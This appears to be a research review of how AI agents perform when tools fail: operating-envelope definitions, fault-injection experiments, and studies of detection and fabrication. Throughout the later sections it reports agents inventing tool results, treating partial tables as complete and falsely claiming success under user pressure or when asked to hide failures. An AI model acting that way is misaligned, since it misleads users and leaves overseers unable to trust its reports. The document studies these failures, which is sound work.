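- **Λ, the autonomy level,** runs from L0, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the agent acts alone and reports afterwards. The example agent is at L2, so it acts within its limits and escalates when it is uncertain.

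A run complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action is in Π, the subjects are in Σ, and all the conditions in Φ and Γ are true. This rule does not include the autonomy level, so an L0 agent that acted without approval would still comply unless another part of the envelope required approval.

No part of the tuple records whether a dependency works. If the sanctions list goes offline, the agent has the same permissions as before. A developer could add a condition to Φ, such as "never clear a customer while the sanctions list is unavailable", because the rule checks Φ against the current situation at each step. The example includes no such condition. At L2 the agent might escalate, but only if the outage lowers its confidence.

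Tuan and Sanyal also propose a signed certificate for agents that pass their tests. It becomes invalid when the agent's code, its model or the underlying description of the industry's rules changes. That list doesn't include changes to an outside company's tool, so an agent could stop working because a tool's interface changed and still hold a valid certificate. Their experiments compared ways of writing test scenarios. Their method covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for a method based on invented users. They didn't test whether an agent with such an envelope behaves more safely.

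Other definitions are similarly fixed. Khlaaf's version of the ODD for AI has five categories: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age, and assets. It lists programming interfaces and tooling as items to consider, but not whether they are working. Park's "agentic job description" specifies an agent's mission, workplace, scope, operational context and evaluation method. It separates software, which can't refuse a command, from people, who can, but has no entry for either being unavailable. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on robots, makes permissions depend on the environment, the organisation's policy and the human authority arrangements. Its example environments include a simulation and a space shared with people, and a developer could presumably add "camera blocked".

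Cuneo and colleagues' "agent operating envelope" covers permitted and prohibited actions, approvals, spending and other limits, and conditions for escalating or withdrawing permission. When a dependency changes, the organisation reassesses the agent. It may narrow or suspend the agent's activity as a protective measure, but must make a new decision before widening it. In their example of a fictional bank, losing a required payment control immediately blocks new payments. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

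Several definitions from 2026 give different results when a dependency fails. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an action is inside the "delegation envelope" only if it meets four conditions, which cover its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. An outage that removes the evidence would take the action out of the envelope, although the definition doesn't mention outages.

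*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) addresses the case where an agent can't check a limit. The system executes an action if its conditions are true, denies it if they are false, and halts if it can't observe something it needs or is too uncertain about it. While the lookup is down, the agent doesn't know whether the customer with the cracked kettle is entitled to a refund, so it would halt rather than deny the refund, which would mean she isn't entitled to one. The system then waits and tries again, and it can also narrow what the agent may do when only some of the conditions are known. However, the published procedure doesn't limit how long the system waits, so a permanent fault would leave the customer waiting forever.

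Roy (2026), in *SCOPE-DT*, gives each dependency d a value v_d, which is 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. A group Q of dependencies supports an action if at least k of them are valid:

Σ v_d ≥ k, summed over every d in Q

If the refund agent could get a delivery date from either the order system or the courier, k would be 1, and the agent could keep working if one of them went down. If it needed both, k would be 2. Roy tested the method on 74,719 computer-generated actions. It let unsafe actions through in under 1% of cases and completed about 96% of the safe actions that the fault hadn't affected. Suspending everything let no unsafe actions through but completed none of the safe ones. The test involved no language model, and the method relies on accurate records of what each action depends on.

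*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that reduces an agent's permissions when the evidence that justified them stops applying. A trading agent in a disrupted market might have to make smaller trades, ask for approval or only give recommendations. Each change in permissions gets a new version number, so the system can reject queued orders that were approved under the old limits. Shajari tested this with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. These tests show that the mechanism can work, but not that it prevents harm.

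The closest thing to a working example is a system for running a solar telescope, *JW-ASTClaw* (2026). Its four levels are full operation with a remote language model, operation with a local model, a set of fixed rules, and manual observation. The levels specify what makes the decisions rather than which actions are allowed. The system leaves full operation after three consecutive failed calls to the remote model and returns after a single success, so an intermittent fault could make it switch back and forth repeatedly.

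## Experiments on how much task performance tool faults cost

A developer deciding whether to let an agent continue with a broken tool needs to know how much worse the agent will perform. Researchers measure this by breaking tools on purpose and comparing the results with runs where the tools work.

### How fault injection works

Fault injection means causing faults deliberately, under control, to see how a system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of teams of agents, gives the usual reason for doing it: many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. With a tool-calling agent, the convenient place to inject a fault is the point where the harness's request goes out to the tool and the result comes back. For the refund agent, the procedure might be:

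1. A researcher runs a set of refund tasks with every tool working and counts how many the agent gets right.
2. She places a small program between the harness and the order lookup.
3. When the agent calls the lookup, this program either passes the call on untouched or applies a fault. It can return a 503 error without contacting the shop's system, hold back the answer for 30 seconds, or change the delivery date in the real answer.
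4. She runs the same tasks again and compares the two sets of results.

The agent's own code stays the same throughout. The researcher can then report the loss in percentage points or as the share of performance that the agent keeps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the share:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

Experiments can measure the effect of tool faults as accuracy points lost (Acc₀ − Acc_fault) or as the share of accuracy kept (Acc_fault / Acc₀), where Acc₀ is the agent's accuracy with working tools and Acc_fault is its accuracy with faults. The choice matters when comparing a strong agent with a weak one. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% loses more points than one that falls from 40% to 25%, but it keeps a larger share of its accuracy (0.75 against 0.63).

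A planned fault has no effect if the agent never calls the broken tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two types of fault aimed at a particular tool took effect in only 71% and 74% of runs, even though the researchers had picked tools from a known solution to each task. Averaging over all runs therefore understates how much a fault reduces performance when it takes effect.

Fault injection also says nothing about how often faults happen. Suppose that fault f affects a share p_f of an agent's tasks and costs L_f points on each of them. If faults don't overlap, the total loss is

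Σ p_f · L_f, summed over all faults

The experiment estimates L_f, but the researcher chooses how often to inject each fault, so p_f must come from another source. An outage that takes 60 points off the score on one task in a thousand lowers the average by 0.06 points. A stale lookup that takes off only 5 points, but on one task in twenty, lowers it by 0.25 points.

### Errors that a retry can fix

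Gupta's *ReliabilityBench*, from January 2026, describes an agent's reliability with a single function, R(k, ε, λ), which is the share of tasks the agent completes under three kinds of strain:

- **k** is the number of attempts at the same task, all of which must succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, with each attempt independent, succeeds twice in a row 81% of the time.
- **ε** is how heavily the researcher has reworded the task. At 0 the wording is the original, and at 0.2 it includes paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through.
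- **λ** is the intensity of the faults. At 0.2, the level Gupta tested, each tool call has a 17.5% chance of going wrong.

At the same λ, longer tasks are more likely to encounter a fault. If each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, a task with two tool calls encounters at least one 32% of the time, and a task with five calls 62% of the time.

Gupta ran 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. He compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and calling tools, with Reflexion agents, which also reflect on their failures and revise their approach. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 lowered reliability by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion. The ReAct agents recovered from 38 of the 47 faults they met (81%), and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta suggests that reflection may amplify the effects of a fault, but a gap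 this large in recovery rates would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

The paper's headline result, a fall from 96.9% to 88.1%, is the effect of rewording the tasks as ε goes from 0 to 0.2. It is easy to misread as the effect of tool faults.

Gupta also tried the fault types separately, with 80 runs for each:

| Faults injected | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
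| Partial responses only | 78 |
| A mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

He concludes that rate limits do the most damage, and he saw agents abandon a task after a rate-limit error instead of trying again. But the ranking rests on very few runs, since the results for rate limits and the mixture differ by only two runs. The mixture also did less harm here than in the main experiment, possibly because many of the tasks there were also reworded. Both models are now old, and 20 simulated tasks are a small sample of what agents do.

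Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on much longer tasks in *AgentCE-Bench*. The agent has to fill the gaps in a timetable so that each course meets its slot's rules and the whole timetable stays within limits such as total price. The researchers refused tool calls at random, with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3. Repeating a refused call would usually have worked, but the one model they tested this way, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, still performed noticeably worse at 0.1 and worse again at 0.3. Performance fell most on tasks with many gaps and many misleading options.

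One reason may be the number of refusals. This model averaged 156 steps per task in the main experiment, so if most steps are tool calls, a failure rate of 0.1 means roughly fifteen refusals per task. Yang and colleagues present the results as heat maps and do not report an average loss. The heat maps cover one of the benchmark's six subject areas, with a single task for each combination of settings, which is enough to show the direction of the effect but not its size.

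### Runs that finish with worse answers

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP server and can apply six faults:

| Fault operator | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Minor mistake | The real result with some characters replaced |
| Incorrect output | The real result with some words replaced |
| Invalid output | A value of the wrong type |
| Explicit error | An error message |
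| Delayed response | The real result, 30 seconds late |
| Silent drop | No answer at all |

The experiment based its mix of injected faults on fault reports about public MCP servers, so about two-thirds of the mix was permanent explicit errors. It used 25 tasks, two open models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B) and three agent frameworks. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times without the fault injector, three times with an injector that changed nothing, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model graded the finished runs out of 10.

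With faults, the average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23, while the share of runs that finished fell only from 98% to 93%.

The two figures are so far apart because a run counted as finished if it ended within its time and step limits and without a crash. The refund agent could meet that standard during an outage by sending the customer a useless reply. A shop that monitored only the share of conversations its agent finished would therefore see only a small dip during a serious failure. The unfinished runs, which scored zero, explain little of the fall in score. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score still dropped by 57%.

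Iannillo and colleagues classed 56% of the runs in the fault condition as partly degraded, meaning that the agent usually finished but with a much poorer result. The loss varied widely by task, with scores falling by 19% for converting units, by 82% for a task about national parks that needed a long chain of calls, and by 97% for one that relied on live data about video games.

Grades can also mislead, as the unit conversions show. In one run, the agent worked out every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but only 1.2 for its use of tools. Runs with such poor tool use earned 16% of all fulfilment credit under faults, compared with 5% when the tools worked. An agent can't rely on memory in this way when a task depends on particular facts, such as when a certain kettle arrived.

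The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 measures what the user loses, but not all of it is due to bad behaviour by the agents. More than 90% of the fault mixture was permanent, and each task drew on the tools of one server. If the only tool that could answer a question never came back, even a perfect agent would have failed the task. However, no fault occurred in 12% of the runs in the fault condition, and excluding those runs raises the drop from 60% to 67%.

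Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that took effect were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about faults that clear up by themselves.

### Explicit and silent failures

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated the effect of a fault's persistence from the effect of an error message. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault (explicit or silent, and transient or permanent), for a total of 2,000 test cases. A transient fault affects only the first call to the tool.

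In the silent failures, which Zhu and colleagues call "implicit", the tool returns corrupted data that is correctly formatted but makes no sense, such as a temperature of −50°C for a city or a confirmed booking with no booking number. The researchers fixed each false response in advance, so every model got the same one. They also worked out every valid way of completing each task, so they could tell a sensible change of plan from a lucky guess.

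After a permanent fault, the agent has to find another tool or, if no other tool works, stop and report the problem. For six of the nine models, the table shows the percentage of tasks each handled correctly with an ordinary prompt.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
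| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 60 | 33 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 68 | 35 | 12 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 | 42 | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 42 | 41 | 17 | 6 | 5 |

The column for silent, transient faults is the most striking. These models succeeded in at most 12% of the tasks, even though repeating the call once would have produced the correct data. The corruption was also meant to be obvious to anyone who read it. An agent would presumably find an outdated record, such as yesterday's copy of an order, even harder to catch because it looks normal.

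Zhu and colleagues also measured the recovery rate, the share of runs hit by a fault in which the agent took a valid way out. Even when the prompt warned that tools might fail, the rate was on average 37 percentage points lower for silent failures than for explicit ones. The gap was 54 points for transient faults and 21 for permanent ones. It was smaller for permanent faults mainly because agents recovered from only 38% of the explicit ones, compared with 81% of the explicit transient ones.

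A quarter of the tasks had no alternative route, so the correct response to a permanent fault in them was to stop. With the ordinary prompt, no model handled more than 9% of these tasks correctly when the error was explicit. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told the agents to complete every part of the task and gave them no instructions about stopping. An operating envelope that also omits those instructions may well produce the same result.

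A smaller experiment, *AgentCheck* (2026), found a similar pattern. Five agent configurations passed 92% of their runs when a tool failed to execute properly, but just under half when it returned poor data. Each configuration had only ten runs per type of fault, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

### Do larger models tolerate faults better?

Larger models often complete more tasks than smaller ones, with or without faults, but none of these experiments shows that larger models keep a larger share of their performance when tools break.

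Iannillo and colleagues compared each model's score under faults with its own score without them. The estimated difference between the 120B and 20B models on this measure was close to zero (−0.009), but the 95% confidence interval, −0.39 to 0.37, is consistent with a sizeable advantage for either model.

The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults than the smaller one (91.1% against 95.6%). About half of that gap existed without faults, and the rest could be chance. Eighteen of the larger model's 20 unfinished runs hit the time limit. It tends to write longer outputs, so it may have been slow rather than bad at handling errors. When it did finish, it scored slightly higher than the smaller model (3.68 against 3.26).

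In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues plotted success without faults and recovery rate against model size for six open models, and fitted a straight line to each. For every tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), success without faults rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points. From the ratio of these gains, they conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with scale than ordinary task performance.

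The ratio of 3.66 is precise for a sample of only six models, which come from several companies that train them differently. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-397B, belong to the same family and differ in size by a factor of eleven. The line predicts that the larger one should gain about 19 points in success without faults and about 5 points in recovery rate. It gained 0.5 and 0.1 points in one set of runs, and 6.5 and 3.2 in another. The slopes therefore probably reflect differences between companies a good deal, and the ratio shouldn't be taken as a general rule about model size.

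The table better supports the broader claim that a model's ordinary skill can differ from its fault tolerance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the nine models when nothing went wrong, but it lost 28 points to an error that a retry would have fixed. The two Qwen models started far lower and lost almost nothing. Claude's drop probably reflects habit more than ability, because its score rose to 75.5% once its prompt mentioned that tools might fail.

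Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested twelve models on ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks in which every fault leaves a way to reach the right answer. The faults include outdated documentation, arguments lost on the way to the tool, and sources that disagree. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%, about the same as a 35B Qwen model with reasoning on (41.9%). With reasoning off, that Qwen model solved 37.2%, less than an older, smaller Qwen model that also doesn't reason (40.3%). These scores measure success under faults, not how much the faults reduced it, so a model may rank high only because it is good at the tasks.

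Price is also a poor guide to reliability. In Gupta's experiments, GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was about equally reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over 24 months. Their overall reliability score also includes consistency between runs and how well a model predicts its own mistakes, so it doesn't measure fault tolerance alone.

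### The design of the agent

A better harness might reduce the losses from faults, which a bigger model doesn't reliably do. Iannillo and colleagues found that agents built with LangChain, a popular framework, lost the least under faults. Agents using a plan-and-execute loop lost 0.93 points more out of 10, and those built with OpenAI's kit lost 0.84 more. Both differences are of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

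After a failure, the plan-and-execute loop usually made a new plan with a different tool, while LangChain and OpenAI's kit more often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. Trying another tool exposes the agent to more faults. Runs with the plan-and-execute loop met 8.6 faults on average, against 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI's kit. LangChain agents also gave the most answers with little or no support from tools, in 14 of 150 runs under faults, and the grader tended to reward such answers. LangChain's lead may come partly from meeting fewer faults and partly from how the grader treated these unsupported answers.

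AgentChaos, by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), alters replies from the model service rather than the tools, for example by cutting the replies short, emptying them or garbling their text. The researchers ran five agent systems with four models and 65 fault configurations.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the faults lowered MapCoder's score by 48.6 percentage points when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three other systems lost between 18 and 24 points. MapCoder passes work from a planner to a coder to a debugger, so a damaged plan can corrupt every later step. According to the AgentChaos documentation, a single fault early in a pipeline lowered success by up to 84 points. AutoGen, one of the systems that lost less, lets a coder run its program and try again.

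MapCoder lost between 46 and 49 points with each of the four models, but the ranking of some other systems changed with the model. MAD, in which agents debate each other, lost more than EvoMAC when both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (24.2 points against 18.5) and less when both ran on GPT-5.2 (18.3 against 23.5). These figures come from a table on the project's website, which nevertheless claims that the ranking is identical for every model. The results support the narrower conclusion that MapCoder was much more fragile than three other designs.

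Truncated tool replies hurt task performance more than any other type of fault. The system usually retried after an error, but it could mistake a partial reply for a complete one and use it in the next step.

When the researchers damaged every reply, the sturdier designs lost their advantage, and performance fell by up to 62 points. A loop that lets the model correct its mistakes doesn't help if each correction also arrives damaged. At that point, only the harness can stop the agent or hand the task to a person.

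## Experiments on whether agents notice and report a failed tool

A benchmark that counts completed tasks gives a refund agent the same failing score whether it admits that the order lookup is down or makes up a delivery date. But a customer who hears about the outage can write again tomorrow, while probably nobody will question a made-up date that looks genuine.

The invented date is a fabrication, meaning that the agent asserts a specific result that it never obtained or that its evidence doesn't support. Telling the customer about the outage is an honest failure, meaning that the agent reports that it couldn't get the result. An agent can fail honestly only if it notices that something is wrong, so some researchers now measure noticing separately from success.

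### How often agents notice

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Obada Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated systems, such as a file store, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Every tool worked in a fifth of the 1,920 trials, and in the rest one tool call was set to go wrong partway through. Three of the four faults produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool, or a call rejected because a parameter had a new name. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list missing an item.

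A separate model then read the tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It wasn't told which trials contained a fault.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the expected state |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
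| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Across the three explicit errors, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. The 58.8% for wrong values suggests that agents catch most of those too, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked normally. Some of these reports may concern something else in the task, and some may be the judge's mistakes, since it agreed with a human on only 86% of the trials they both coded. If background reports are equally common with and without a fault, the share of faults that agents really notice is

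d = (p − b) / (1 − b)

where p is the share of faulty trials with a report and b is the background share. This gives about 88% for explicit errors and 44% for wrong values. The second figure is rough, because with only 24 tasks the 95% confidence interval around 58.8% runs from 46% to 71%.

The recovery figures also need a baseline. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the simulated system in the same state as a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. Because models vary from run to run, two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, with 84% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for three of the other models. A 60% recovery rate after a timeout is therefore close to normal variation and shouldn't be read as a 40% loss. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

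Recovery after a wrong value was also close to normal, but this measure misses harm that leaves the shop's records as they would have been without the fault. For example, a customer might ask the refund agent when her parcel arrived, and the agent might pass on a wrong date.

Agents that noticed a problem recovered about as often as agents that didn't (55.6% against 55.7%), but that comparison mixes faults that are easy to miss with faults that are hard to recover from. Among faults of the same type, agents that noticed the problem were more likely to recover. That link weakened once Kraishan also controlled for differences between models, and what remained could be due to chance.

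Kraishan also tried telling the agent to check, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. The instruction made no measurable difference. For wrong values, detection went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered one wording and two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so other prompts might do better. The instruction may have failed because an agent often has no particular expectation to check against. For example, the refund agent calls the lookup because it doesn't know the delivery date.

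### Fabrication and honest failure

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents tell the user at the end of a task. They gave four agents 30 tasks on a real file system, with real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Some of the faults were also real. For example, they created a permission fault by changing a file's settings so that the operating system refused to open it. Every task had a known correct answer and an alternative way to reach it.

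Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents gave the correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, and fabricated in 6% to 26%. Success rates alone don't show how often a model fabricates: DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct about equally often (68% and 63%), but Claude fabricated more than three times as often (19% against 5.5%).

The type of fault also made a large difference. The table gives the outcomes for six of the nine types, as percentages of runs.

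| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Denied permission was the hardest fault to work around, so it gave agents the most opportunities to fabricate. But among runs that didn't end in a correct answer, agents fabricated in only 16% after a denial, compared with 37% after a timeout and 63% after a partial result.

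The 38.3% for partial results is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, it changed nothing, for example because the tool had returned only one row and there was nothing to cut. The honest-failure figures are probably slightly too high, since Kaynar and colleagues put runs that produced no answer in the same category, including those where the agent ran out of steps before replying.

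The paper concludes that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. But by its own calculation, the fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8%, so neither explains much. The conclusion also depends heavily on one fault type, partial results. Fabrication rates for the other eight fault types range from 6% to 16%, a narrower spread than the one between the four models.

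### Silent ingestion

In one task, an agent had to add up the revenue in a table. The tool returned only half the rows, without an error. The agent added up those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. An agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees the data, doesn't retry or flag anything, and builds its answer on it. The word "fabrication" can give the wrong impression here, because the agent didn't invent the figure. Its arithmetic was right for the rows it had, and only the claim about "all rows" was false. That also makes the error hard to catch afterwards, since a checker that compares the answer with the tool's output will find that they match. (This limits the study's own remedy, a second model that monitors the first.)

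In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 28% of those runs ended in fabrication. This is evidence against the explanation that agents keep retrying a broken tool until they give up or run out of steps, and then make something up.

Kaynar and colleagues also report that agents fabricated in 7% of runs in which they retried a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 21% of runs with at most one such retry. This doesn't show that retrying makes agents less likely to fabricate, because nearly all the runs with the most dangerous fault, a partial result, fall into the low-retry group. A partial result never visibly fails, so it can't lead to such a retry.

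A further experiment gives stronger evidence because it kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. The benefit of a clear message varied by model. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message, but for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, it fell only from 37% to 33%.

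An instruction to be honest has the same weakness as Kraishan's instruction to check. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but stayed at about 40% for partial results. An agent that treats a partial table as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

### Results that look usable

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, isolated the moment after the tool responds. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, forced it to call the tool, and made sure that the response was useless. When the response was marked as an error, the model was never dishonest under their standard prompt. When the response was marked "ok", the rate depended on what was in it:

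- 45.3% when a placeholder reading "[REDACTED]" stood in for the value
- 23.3% when the value was garbled
- 18.6% when the data was stale
- 8.1% when the result was empty
- 3.5% when the response broke off before the value

These rates include cases where the model repeated the useless content as its answer, such as giving the balance as "#Zx!!". That reply is bad, but the customer can see that something is wrong with it, which she couldn't with an invented balance. The rates also include occasional false excuses, such as a claim that the model isn't allowed to see balances.

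Truncated data was the safest silent fault in this experiment and the most dangerous in the file-system study. The results are compatible because Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the value the user wanted, which left an obvious gap, whereas a revenue table cut in half still looks complete. For the refund agent, a record that ends before the delivery date would be fairly safe, but a list that shows only two of a customer's three earlier refunds would not.

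Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none specifies what the model should do when a tool fails. With the prompt from CrewAI, a popular framework, Gemini was dishonest in about a quarter of cases, but the test procedure was slightly different, so this figure is hard to compare with the others.

*AgentCheck* found that agents handled failed tools much better than poor data. In one test, its developers, Mazumder and Lia, asked five agents for India's current population and had the tool return the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The figure was labelled with its year, so the agents could see that it was old, but three presented it as current. DeepSeek flagged it as out of date, and GPT-4.1 mini answered with a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

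Empty results were the hardest fault in the suite. The agents passed an average of 4.2 out of 10 scenarios, where passing meant treating an empty result as missing information rather than a negative answer. Mazumder and Lia wrote the poor-data scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

Agents sometimes mishandled explicit errors too. Llama 3.3 70B handled only 3 of 10 timeouts correctly. In one case, a tool for validating a scheduled job timed out, but the agent reported that the schedule was valid and that it had created the job.

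A larger test had a similar result. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) disturbed the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output or the runtime environment in 15,456 cases across seven models. Disturbed tool outputs caused the most trouble.

### When the tool is right and the model doubts it

A model can also disregard a tool that works. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool. Each tool returned a value that differed from the one the model was likely to give without it, such as an unexpected share price. To pass, the model had to call the tool and report the value it returned.

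The best model, Grok-4.3, passed 86.3% of these tasks. Models failed mostly by not calling the tool at all, which happened in 12% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model. They rarely added invented details to a result they had received (0.13% to 2.42%). In two further runs, which Soni left out of the ranking, the models made no valid tool calls but sometimes still wrote answers that credited a tool and gave plausible values.

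Unlike the tools in the fault experiments, those in Soni's ToolFailBench never fail, so a model that rejects a surprising share price fails the test. In Kraishan's test, a model could fail by accepting a surprising fuel level. Training an agent to do better on one test could therefore make it worse on the other. To do well on both, the agent needs evidence beyond its own surprise, such as the year on the census figure or a second source.

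### Pressure from the user

Agents may not report a tool failure honestly when the user pushes for an answer, even if the error is visible. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks. In each task, the model saw a request and the record of a tool call that had plainly failed, for example because an attachment was missing, a program had crashed or permission was denied. Some requests were neutral. Others were urgent, suggested the expected answer, demanded a choice between options, or asked the model to hide the failure.

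With an ordinary prompt, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. The rate was highest for Claude Sonnet 5 (34%) and lowest for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B (6%), with GPT-5.6 Terra at 25%.

These averages combine very different rates for different kinds of request. In the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the false-success rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice. Most of the remaining false successes came from requests to hide the failure, and the rate for other kinds of request was close to zero. This agrees with Sethi and colleagues' finding that a model under no such pressure reports explicit errors honestly. The refund agent might explain an outage properly to most customers but give a false answer to one who wrote "just tell me yes or no, am I within the 30 days?"

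Each kind of request came with different tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the wording alone caused the difference. No second person checked the human grading, either. Still, the result is a reason not to test an agent only with polite, neutral requests.

### Newer models and missing tools

Much of the evidence on frontier models concerns tools that were missing from the start, which is a simpler problem than a tool that breaks during a task. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the task needed a tool that was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 reported that it was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to go ahead. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools and invented the results. In another case, a model correctly reported that it had no word-counting tool but completed the later steps anyway.

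According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave its models 500 prompts that called for tools they didn't have, such as a command line or a database. Mythos Preview avoided making anything up in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 61.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call and a fake result.

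In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported further progress. In about 4,100 simulated investigations run by another model, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models and was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The score for inputs combines files, tool outputs and user messages, so it doesn't separately measure how the model behaves when tools break. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, in that it more often followed instructions to assert something false when the harm seemed low. This is a reason for caution, given the earlier results for requests that demand a choice.

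None of the fault-injection experiments tested Mythos 5.1. The four agents in the file-system study were much weaker, and today's best models may well fabricate less. They could still fail to notice when a tool returns only half a table, because a model can report accurately on the data it received without detecting that some is missing.

### Does reasoning help?

Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it responds, and an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models treated faults as problems less often, which suggests that reasoning makes agents worse at handling faults. Kaynar and colleagues' results suggest that it makes them better, because their agents fabricated more when the researchers removed the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before acting.

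In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that needed a tool but gave them either no tool or an irrelevant one. Two Qwen3 models invented or misused tools more often when their optional "thinking" mode was on.

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers counted | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* | Reasoning model and its ordinary sibling | Text that treats the result as a problem | 9.3 points less noticing |
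| Kaynar and colleagues | Same agent with and without written reasoning | Wrong final answer stated as fact | 8.3 points less fabrication |
| Yin and colleagues | Same model with thinking on and off | Invented or misused tools | 1 to 21 points more |

Removing the chain of thought raised fabrication for every model and every type of fault, including faults much like those Kraishan tested, so the disagreement isn't explained by the types of fault used.

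Differences in training explain at most part of the gap between reasoning models and their siblings. Training can have a large effect. When Yin and colleagues trained a small model to use tools, its rate of invented tools rose from 35% to 41% without a reasoning step and to 90% with one. But the Qwen3 models got worse when the researchers only switched thinking on. Kraishan's Claude pair was presumably also a single model with thinking on and off, and the reasoning version noticed 6 points less often, though that difference didn't hold up in every analysis.

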